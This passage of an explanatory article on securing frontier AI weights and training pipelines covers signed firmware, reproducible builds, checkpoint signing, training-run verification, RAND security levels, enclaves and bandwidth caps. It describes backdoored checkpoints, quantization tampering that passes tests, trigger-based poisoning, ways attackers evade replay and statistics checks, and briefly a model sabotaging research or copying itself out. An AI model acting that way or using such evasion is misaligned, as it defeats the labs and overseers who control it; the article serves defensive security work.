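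Caliptra also lets the chip's owner sign Caliptra's own firmware alongside the manufacturer. If a manufacturer such as NVIDIA required both signatures for the rest of an accelerator's firmware, the chip would start new firmware only after both the manufacturer and the lab's threshold of signers, for example three of five, had approved it.

However, the lab's signers, like Bybit's, would be unable to read what they approved, so an owner's signature is most useful against stolen keys and updates the lab didn't ask for. The approved list already gives a lab much of this protection, but only after the firmware has started.

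A lab that wants a second signature has to ask for it early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers have little influence once a chip's architecture is settled.

#### Published hashes and outside review

NVIDIA's reference values are already public. The IETF, the internet standards body, describes how anyone can query the service for lists of these values covering GPU firmware, network cards and switches. Customers could therefore compare firmware in the same way as drivers, but they could not tell from a hash what the firmware does.

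The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data centre hardware, runs a programme called SAFE in which a manufacturer gives its firmware source to an approved security company for review. The reviewer publishes a short signed report that includes the firmware's hash, so customers can tell which version it covers. A reviewer who also rebuilt the firmware and compared the hashes could catch a change made during NVIDIA's build. Large buyers should make such a review a condition of purchase. The manufacturer would give up little secrecy, because only the reviewer sees the code.

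#### Testing chips on delivery

The SL5 Standard would have labs test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that they keep the host out of protected memory, produce valid reports and reject unsigned firmware. These tests would miss a backdoor that leaves all three features working. If an attacker has tampered with 1% of a delivery of 10,000 chips so that one of these features fails, testing 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered chips. If the attacker tampered with only ten, the chance falls to about 26%, so the lab should test every accelerator that will hold its most sensitive weights.

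## Signing checkpoints that cannot be rebuilt

An accelerator with approved firmware will run whatever weights the inference server loads into it. A lab can work out the correct digest for the server software by rebuilding it, but it can't do this for a checkpoint, because two honest training runs on the same code and data produce different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus also point out that nobody can tell what a model will do just by inspecting its weights, whereas people can work out what a container image or a training script does from its contents.

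### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store the numbers used in training with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The answer depends on where it starts:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \to 100 + 0.4 \to 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \to 100 + 0.8 \to 101$$

In the first order, rounding removes the 0.4 both times. In the second, the two small numbers together are large enough to survive.

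At each training step, a GPU adds up long lists of small numbers to calculate how far to move each weight. It divides a list among many threads and then combines their partial sums, which is called parallel reduction. If the threads add to a shared total as they finish, one slow thread changes the order of addition. The order can also change when accelerators combine their results over the network.

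The choice of GPU kernel also affects the order of arithmetic operations, and automatic tuning can pick different kernels on identical machines. Different chips round differently too. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation whose result is 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100.

If two training runs differ in the last digit of one weight, their calculations at the next step differ slightly, which makes more weights differ. Over millions of steps, the difference between the two runs' weights grows.

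If a lab trains a model twice and the digests differ, the difference doesn't show whether either checkpoint was tampered with. A match with a signed digest shows that a checkpoint is the file somebody signed, but not that the declared code and data produced it. An attacker who takes over the training cluster can plant a backdoor in a checkpoint that still has a valid chain of attestations.

### What a lab can sign

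A model is usually a directory of files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing the whole directory. A manifest lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so the lab doesn't have to repackage the model. The lab can sign with a stored key or with Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

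Signing only the weights leaves the templates and metadata files around them unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack through these files, which people often change after signing. Signing the complete bundle and checking it at inference time prevents the attack.

Signatures also have to be checked. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing those signatures on the serving side is still manual.

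*Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) separates three kinds of claim that a signature can support. An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim identifies the process and inputs that produced the model, including datasets and code. A property claim might give a test score. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) so far mostly supports integrity claims, although its manifest can include dataset files. Maruseac and colleagues want to add details such as training data sources and hardware.

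All three claims are only as trustworthy as the system that produces them. Google, which helped develop the signing software, says the software lets users trust a model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". An attacker who controls the builder breaks that assumption. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues) lists a compromised training process as a separate threat from a modified upload or a compromised model hub, and signing addresses only the last two.

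#### A chain of checkpoints

A long training run saves many checkpoints. The lab can sign a record for each one that includes the hash of the record before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, H(W_i), H(O_i), H(D_i), H(P_i))$$

Here $W_i$ is the weights, $O_i$ is the optimizer state (running averages that help determine the size of each change to the weights), $D_i$ is the list of data used since the last checkpoint, and $P_i$ is the training image with its settings.

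The links show that the records belong to a single run. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) warn in *SciCheck* that without such a check, someone could submit records from one run with the finished model from another.

If an insider overwrites some of the weights in a stored checkpoint, the file will no longer match its record, so the training job can refuse to resume from it and the lab can return to the previous checkpoint. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication.

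But the training program computes these records, so a program that an attacker altered during its build can produce a consistent chain of backdoored checkpoints.

### Hashing weights on the accelerator

A lab that checks a model only when it arrives may later load weights that someone has changed on disk. Checking at every load is safer but slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a CPU needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion parameters. Some systems also load weights straight from storage into GPU memory, so the weights never pass through the CPU.

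Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the GPU. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, has a separate thread hash each block, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. PyTorch scatters a model's layers around GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of reading them:

- Copying all the layers into one place first needs as much extra memory as the model itself, or 8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL.
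- Reading the layers where they are needs only 54 megabytes extra and is usually fastest.
- Hashing each layer separately is usually slower, but it lets a lab confirm that fine-tuning changed only the layers it was supposed to change.

The second method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, with the largest gain for SHA-3. For SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions for, Sentry was at most about 30 times as fast on the same GPU.

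Datasets need a different kind of hash because training shuffles the examples, and a Merkle root depends on their order. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the digests of the individual examples:

$$H(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = h(x_1) + \cdots + h(x_n) \pmod q$$

The total is the same whatever order the data arrives in, so Sentry can add each batch to a running total as it arrives and check the result against the signed total after the last batch. This was up to 180 times as fast as on the processor. However, the lab finds out about a bad example only after training on it, so it needs a checkpoint from before that pass through the data.

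Sentry was tested on models no larger than GPT2-XL, whereas a frontier model is spread over many accelerators. It also assumes that the signing and verifying software can be trusted. A malicious inference server could skip the check, or change the weights after they pass it. Sentry also copies the private signing key into GPU memory, which is a poor fit for a lab. A lab should instead send the finished digest to its signing service, so that the key never leaves its hardware module.

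### When the lab serves a different file

Before serving a model, a lab may quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The quantized file has a different digest, so the signature on the original weights doesn't cover it.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured how often an outsider could repeat this conversion. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories offering models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, and excluded two that had no weight files. For the other 198, they checked whether the publisher had disclosed everything needed to reproduce a quantized file.

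The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories, but no repository fully recorded how its publisher had built the quantization program, and GGUF has no field for this information.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. The published information was enough to reproduce only one. After adding two missing settings, they reproduced seven on x86 processors and five on Arm. One setting was the recipe, which says how many bits each part of the model gets. The other was whether the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice.

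In a separate test, turning off this fusing made the output identical on both kinds of processor for all four quantization types. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

The calibration file, which records how much each weight matters, was harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same data, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original, and using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A lab should therefore save the original calibration file and record its hash.

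#### How much an attacker could hide

If conversions can differ even without tampering, a verifier has to tolerate some differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make small, evenly spread changes to about two million (0.2%) of the quantized weights without exceeding normal variation.

A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Slightly changing the weights for a single token made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the altered model passed all the statistical tests. A similar attack worked on a second prompt but failed on a third. Exact reproduction would have caught each of these changes, since any edit alters the digest.

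Signing the quantized file as well proves who made it, but not that it came from the signed weights. Liu and Tsai propose a signed manifest that records the original weights' hash, the recipe, the calibration data, the build environment and other components such as the tokenizer. Independent rebuilders then repeat the conversion and publish their results.

A lab can do this more easily than an outsider because it knows its own settings. It could treat quantization as an ordinary build and apply the $k$-of-$n$ rule, so that an attacker who altered one converter's output would cause a mismatch. Liu and Tsai tested only conversion on CPUs, though, and methods that run on GPUs may give slightly different results each time. An attacker can also prepare weights that misbehave only after quantization. Even a conversion that nobody has tampered with would produce the misbehaving model, so the lab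 should run its safety tests on the quantized model too.

### Checking the training run

Cesarano and Monperrus recommend using hashes to verify every repeatable step, such as data preparation and quantization, so that only training needs another kind of check. None of the several candidates for that check works if the checker uses a training image that the attacker has altered, because the second run will contain the same malicious code. The checker needs an image from an independent builder. The lab should also fix the order of the data in advance, since a replay would repeat whatever order an attacker had chosen.

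#### Deterministic kernels

A lab can restrict training to kernels that always add numbers in the same order, and repeat the run on identical hardware. The two checkpoints should then match bit for bit. If the second run uses a clean image, an attacker who controls the builder can't change the calculation without being detected. They could still use a poisoned input that both runs share, such as a dataset or dependency that the lab has pinned.

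The second run takes as much computation as the first, and the restricted kernels may be slower. Matching results across different types of GPU is harder still. One method records how each calculation was rounded so that another GPU can round it the same way. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this method has 4.75 times the verification overhead of the paper's own sampling method and needs about 1,149 times the storage.

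#### Replaying sampled segments

Two full runs drift apart, but a short stretch from a saved checkpoint comes out nearly the same each time. This allows a cheaper check:

1. The training job saves checkpoints as it runs and commits to their hashes.
2. After the run ends, the checker picks segments at random.
3. For each segment, the checker loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the steps with the same data and compares the result with the saved one, allowing for rounding differences.

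If a share $s$ of the segments is fake and the checker replays $k$ of them, the run passes with probability of at most about $(1-s)^k$. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with ten segments per run on models of up to 500,000 parameters:

| Share of the run that was fake | Predicted limit on runs that pass | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

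The results above the limit came mostly from unlucky draws. In one case, the check allowed so much rounding error that a partly fake segment passed.

Su and colleagues worked with larger models, including Qwen3-4B, with about four billion parameters. They compared gradients (the adjustments that training computes for the weights) instead of weights, and set the tolerance by measuring honest runs on different GPUs. In one test, an attacker trying to push Qwen3-4B towards chosen wrong answers succeeded 86% of the time, but the success rate fell to zero when the attacker had to stay within the tolerance. Replaying 5% of a fine-tuning run added 14.3% to the total computation.

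Both methods were designed to catch a dishonest trainer, and Su and colleagues also require the trainer to pay a deposit that it loses if caught. The deposit should deter a company from skipping work to save money, but it won't deter an intruder in the lab's own systems, who has no deposit to lose. The intruder may also need to alter only one segment, which a lab that replays 5% of the segments would miss 95% of the time. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the chance of catching a single altered segment was 1.5–12%.

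An attacker with builder control could therefore plant code that acts briefly and hope that nobody replays that segment of the training run. They might also tamper with the optimizer state, which Su and colleagues exclude from their analysis. Replaying every segment would close the first gap, but it means repeating the whole run. That seems worthwhile for a fine-tuning run that takes a few days, but very few labs would do it for a 90-day run.

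#### Comparing statistics

A checker can also test whether a run looks normal. Nguyen and colleagues train a reference model and compare its gradient statistics with those of the submitted run. One statistic measures how consistently the gradients point in the same direction. If an attacker reverses the sign of a random share $s$ of the gradients, this statistic falls to roughly $(1-2s)^2$ of its normal value, so reversing 30% reduces it to about 16%.

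The comparison fails against invented records. When part of a run was fake and its statistics were copied from genuine training with a little noise added, the detectors did barely better than chance. The full check, including replay, also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run.

Testing the finished model isn't sensitive enough either. Su and colleagues manipulated an image classifier so that it gave the wrong answer on ten chosen images, and its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

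An attacker who controls the builder can change almost anything without being detected, because the altered program also reports the statistics used for checking. Comparing those statistics is still useful for finding accidents and clumsy attacks.

#### Attested hardware

Training inside attested hardware can show which image ran on every machine without repeating any of the computation. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this promising but say it doesn't yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

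An altered image on the approved list would still pass the measurement check. If the list contains only images that independent rebuilders have matched, the attacker has to get in after the job starts, for example through a training library that downloads new code while running. That would change the weights without changing the measurement, so replaying some training segments on separate machines would give the lab a chance of noticing.

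## Fitting the controls to fast-changing research code

Independent rebuilds and lists of approved measurements work only if a lab knows in advance which code will run. A lab usually knows this for an inference server, because the server changes through releases. Research code changes much faster. A researcher may edit a training script thirty times in a day and run each version for a few minutes. Researchers also work in notebooks, where they type a few lines, look at the result and decide what to type next, sometimes on a machine that has model weights in memory.

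If a build, a matching rebuild and a signature take 20 minutes altogether, a researcher who makes thirty edits will wait ten hours. Notebooks are even harder to fit into this process, because every line is a new unsigned program.

### RAND's five security levels

The SL5 Standard takes its name from a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

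| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state attackers, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

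The levels draw on interviews with 32 experts, and RAND intends them as a rough guide to how much protection a set of measures gives.

At SL1, a lab only has to check the reputation of important outside software before adopting it. At SL4, all software must meet SLSA's Level 3, and the lab has to verify every dependency separately, because a compliant program can rely on non-compliant ones. Only applications that have passed a security review may run, with exceptions for important business needs. RAND concedes that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies. To follow the requirement literally, a lab might have to maintain its own cut-down version of PyTorch.

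#### Three ways to work with weights

From SL3 upward, even authorised researchers can't simply read the weight files. RAND suggests three alternatives:

- Researchers call functions that the security team has checked. For fine-tuning, one function could run the model forward and another could send gradients back through it.
- Researchers run any code they like on a server that limits its output, for example to 1 gigabyte per person per month, with at most 50 accounts.
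- Researchers work freely in a secured room, on machines with no outside connection, and can't carry electronic devices in or out.

The checked functions are hard to design. If a function returns one weight, someone can call it a trillion times to extract the model's weights. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's answers during training. An engineer could write one that returns the value of weight 17, then weight 18, and so on. A lab that signed one general training program and let researchers change only its settings would have the same problem if a setting could contain a formula.

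The output quota works well against one dishonest employee, who would need 83 years to remove a terabyte at 1 gigabyte a month. It is weaker against a compromised build pipeline. An attacker who put malicious code into a library that all 50 researchers use could draw on every quota and remove the terabyte in 20 months. If the code first compressed the weights from 16 bits each to 4, this would take five months.

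RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows fit none of the three alternatives, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally).

SL3 requires two people to approve each update to the code that controls access to the weights, with no way to force a change through. SL4 also requires each change to wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' devices can't propose and approve it overnight. The attacker in LiteLLM's October incident used two engineers' tokens in much this way. A day's wait might have given someone time to notice, provided the attacker couldn't also turn it off.

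### Protecting training code

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for training code, which add measures to RAND's levels for model weights. The experts they consulted judged software supply chain attacks feasible even for amateurs.

The recommended controls at the third level include reviewed and pinned dependencies, threshold cryptography for the most sensitive keys, and a separate environment for downloading unfamiliar code. The fourth level adds reproducible builds for key software and bans AI coding assistants that send code to an outside company. A lab could presumably keep using its own model as a coding assistant if it runs the model on its own servers.

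Another third-level measure is for build systems to assemble the sensitive parts of a program only for the job that needs them, then delete the assembled copy or restrict access to it. An intruder who breaks in after a build would find less than one who was there during it. But malware that stays on the build machine, as SUNSPOT did, could still collect every part over time.

A lab can divide its secrets into compartments, each open to a different group of people. At the fifth level, the most sensitive compartments may also use different vendors or deployment pipelines, so that one compromised builder doesn't expose them all. Dividing secrets this way slows research considerably, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and their most restrictive measures would suit few labs today.

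### Weight Enclaves and the looser network around them

Thiergart and colleagues reduce the conflict by applying the strictest rules only to code that runs beside the most sensitive weights. Their whole SL5 network is air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), and the Weight Enclaves are isolated areas within it.

| | Weight Enclave | Rest of the SL5 network |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability with the most sensitive models | Experiments, including ones that AI models design and run |
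| Permitted code | Tested, signed programs on an approved list | Code that hasn't had full human review, in confined environments with few privileges |
| Interactive coding | Banned | Permitted |
| Data leaving the area | Limited by hardware | Encrypted links to the lab's other secure sites |

The enclave follows an allow-by-exception rule, which blocks every program that isn't on the list.

Under this design, a researcher could develop a new training method on a small model outside the enclave, editing and rerunning the code freely. Once it worked, they would send it through the release builder and the rebuilders, and it would enter the enclave as a signed image. They might wait for one or two signed builds that day instead of thirty.

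Some faults appear only at full scale, though. If a large training run becomes unstable in its third week, engineers would normally want to inspect it live. Inside an enclave, they would have to add a diagnostic to the code, have the new version tested and signed, and run it again. This restriction would hinder interpretability researchers even more, since much of their work involves asking unplanned questions about the weights. A lab could give them a set of signed queries, but it would have to check that nobody could combine the queries to extract the weights.

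Each enclave must fit inside one facility and can't connect directly to other enclaves, so staff have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted physical media. These limits could rule out training one model across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, might still work if staff carried the updates between sites once a day.

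An air-gapped network also can't serve the public. The standard covers development, training and a lab's internal use. A lab that sold access to the same model would therefore need to keep another copy somewhere less isolated, and an attacker would naturally target that copy.

Version 0.1 is a partial draft. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new accelerator features, and leaves many ordinary controls to later versions.

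### Bandwidth caps as a fallback

Suppose image `c48d`, which contains a poisoned dependency, enters a Weight Enclave. The allow-by-exception rule lets it run because the rebuilders' output matched it and the lab signed it. Thiergart and colleagues' fallback is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave.

Copying $S$ bytes at $R$ bytes per second takes $t = S/R$. For one terabyte at one megabyte per second,

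$$t = \frac{10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 11.6 \text{ days}$$

A thief may not need the full terabyte of weights. RAND advises labs to assume an attacker will copy a 4-bit version, and notes that even part of a model might be dangerous. It recommends setting a cap as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full 1 terabyte | 4-bit copy, 250 gigabytes | With RAND's tenfold discount, 100 gigabytes |
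|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days | 28 hours |
| 1.6 kilobytes per second | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's example for SL4, which limits the data leaving in a year to 5% of the weights' size. This cap works even if nobody detects the theft, whereas at one megabyte per second someone has to notice the traffic within days.

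The stricter cap of 1.6 kilobytes per second would also block most normal use. At about four bytes of text per token, it would allow the whole enclave 400 tokens per second, which a handful of AI agents could use up. One megabyte per second would carry about 250,000 tokens per second, enough for several thousand agents. A public service sending 50 tokens per second to each of a million users would need 200 megabytes per second, which is fast enough for a terabyte to leave in under an hour and a half.

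RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought caps were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Both groups could be right about different systems, because a cap suits a small internal service far better than a large public one.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave, and say that a lab needs other controls if they aren't. To save bandwidth, the lab could remove a model's reasoning from its replies before they leave. It would then have to do any monitoring of that reasoning inside the enclave. The draft leaves open what numbers to use for a bandwidth cap.

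#### What a cap doesn't protect

A cap on outbound bandwidth does very little to protect training code. A 50,000-line program might take up 2 megabytes, which an attacker could copy out in two seconds at one megabyte per second, or in about 21 minutes under the strict cap. Some of the most valuable ideas fit in a few sentences, which would take even less time to send.

A cap also does not protect the weights' decryption key or stop an attacker from altering a model. RAND warns that caps may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

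### When AI writes the code

AI systems now write most of the leading labs' code, and people can't read it all. If a lab's agents write 100,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour, reviewing everything would occupy about 42 people full-time. If the lab has only ten reviewers, they will probably start approving changes they haven't read, and the source attestation will still list two approvals for each change.

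The AI that wrote the code also needs checking. Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside code may contain material designed to fool AI code reviewers. They propose screening all incoming data in an isolated staging area, but admit that the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that attackers could poison a model's training data so that the model leaks secrets when triggered.

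A model might also sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the lab without an outside attacker. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat. Many defences against state attackers would help, but version 0.1 has no controls specifically for this threat.

Having a second AI review changes helps with volume, but if the reviewer and author are the same model, they may share a blind spot or hidden trigger, much as rebuilders can share an infected compiler. A lab should use a different model for review and give each agent its own identity, with permission to propose changes but not approve them. LiteLLM's agent platform instead held a token with all the owner's permissions. The source attestation should also record which model wrote a change and who asked for it.

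Human reviewers should then concentrate on a small part of the code, which seems a better use of their time than skimming everything. A good starting point is RAND's category of sensitive code, which covers anything that can access the weights or affect the system's security. The SL5 Standard allows AI-written experiments to run without full human review because they run in confined environments outside the enclaves.

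The difficulty returns when an experiment succeeds and the lab wants to use its code on the most sensitive model. Someone then has to read the code properly, including any new dependencies the agent added. An agent could make this easier by rewriting the experiment as a small change to code that people have already reviewed.

### What the labs say they have deployed

The leading labs have described some of these controls publicly, usually without enough detail to place them on RAND's scale.

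OpenAI's 2024 account of its research clusters describes admission policies, a default block on outgoing connections, and a rule that several people approve infrastructure code before deployment. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it said that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold its weights, and that two people had to authorise access to the weights.

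Google's account of Binary Authorization describes checks on every service on Borg but doesn't discuss Google DeepMind's research jobs separately. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, recommends RAND security levels for certain models. These levels are targets and don't show which controls DeepMind has deployed.

These descriptions all come from the companies themselves. OpenAI said an outside consultancy had tested its research environment for weaknesses, but its account didn't include the findings. None of the accounts includes a published outside test of whether a malicious signed image could reach the weights and send them out.

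Such tests matter because a control can exist on paper and still fail, as Trail of Bits found with the file check on Meta's server. A good basis for an outside test would be one of RAND's SL4 measures, in which a program inside the protected area continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet. An auditor could publish whether the program ever succeeded without revealing how the defences work.

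The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5 and that, without a change of course, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

### Speed, cost and workarounds

If 500 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day to security checks, the lab loses the equivalent of about 21 full-time researchers. It may also fall behind a competitor with weaker security. In RAND's interviews, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. A few experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, a lab might accept this harm and still have its weights stolen.

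Even if they are right about the most determined states, many other attackers have less money and patience, and each added layer stops some of them. The costs also depend heavily on where a lab applies the rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who favoured strict security and those who stressed its expense mostly agreed that it was both necessary and expensive. They disagreed about whether it was worthwhile for a particular organisation. A lab could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its training know-how.

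A more serious objection is that researchers may work around the controls, which can leave a lab less secure than it was before. A researcher who is tired of waiting might copy the weights to another server or ask a colleague to approve a change without reading it. RAND addresses the copying at SL2 by requiring labs either to prevent unauthorised copies or to search for them regularly. A lab also needs to make the approved route fast. It should measure how long researchers wait for a signed build, and treat a rise in requests for exceptions as a fault to fix.

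#### An order of adoption

RAND generally recommends getting one level's controls working well before spending heavily on the next. For a build and signing pipeline, a sensible order would be:

1. Pin dependencies, set a minimum release age, remove signing keys from source repositories, and track down stray copies of the weights. Researchers will barely notice most of this.
2. Separate the release builder from the research builders, require two people to approve code that can access the weights, and start rebuilding the inference server independently.
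3. Measure normal outgoing traffic for a few weeks, then cap it. Move researchers to checked functions or output quotas one team at a time, beginning with those who only need to run the model.
4. Ban interactive coding beside the most sensitive model once a researcher can get a signed build in perhaps 15 minutes. Extend the ban to other models only if they need it.

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Six months might be enough to change an admission policy or move a team out of notebooks, but is far too short to design a new accelerator or build a secure data centre. A lab that may want SL5 by then has to start on the hardware and buildings now, while it is still pinning its dependencies.
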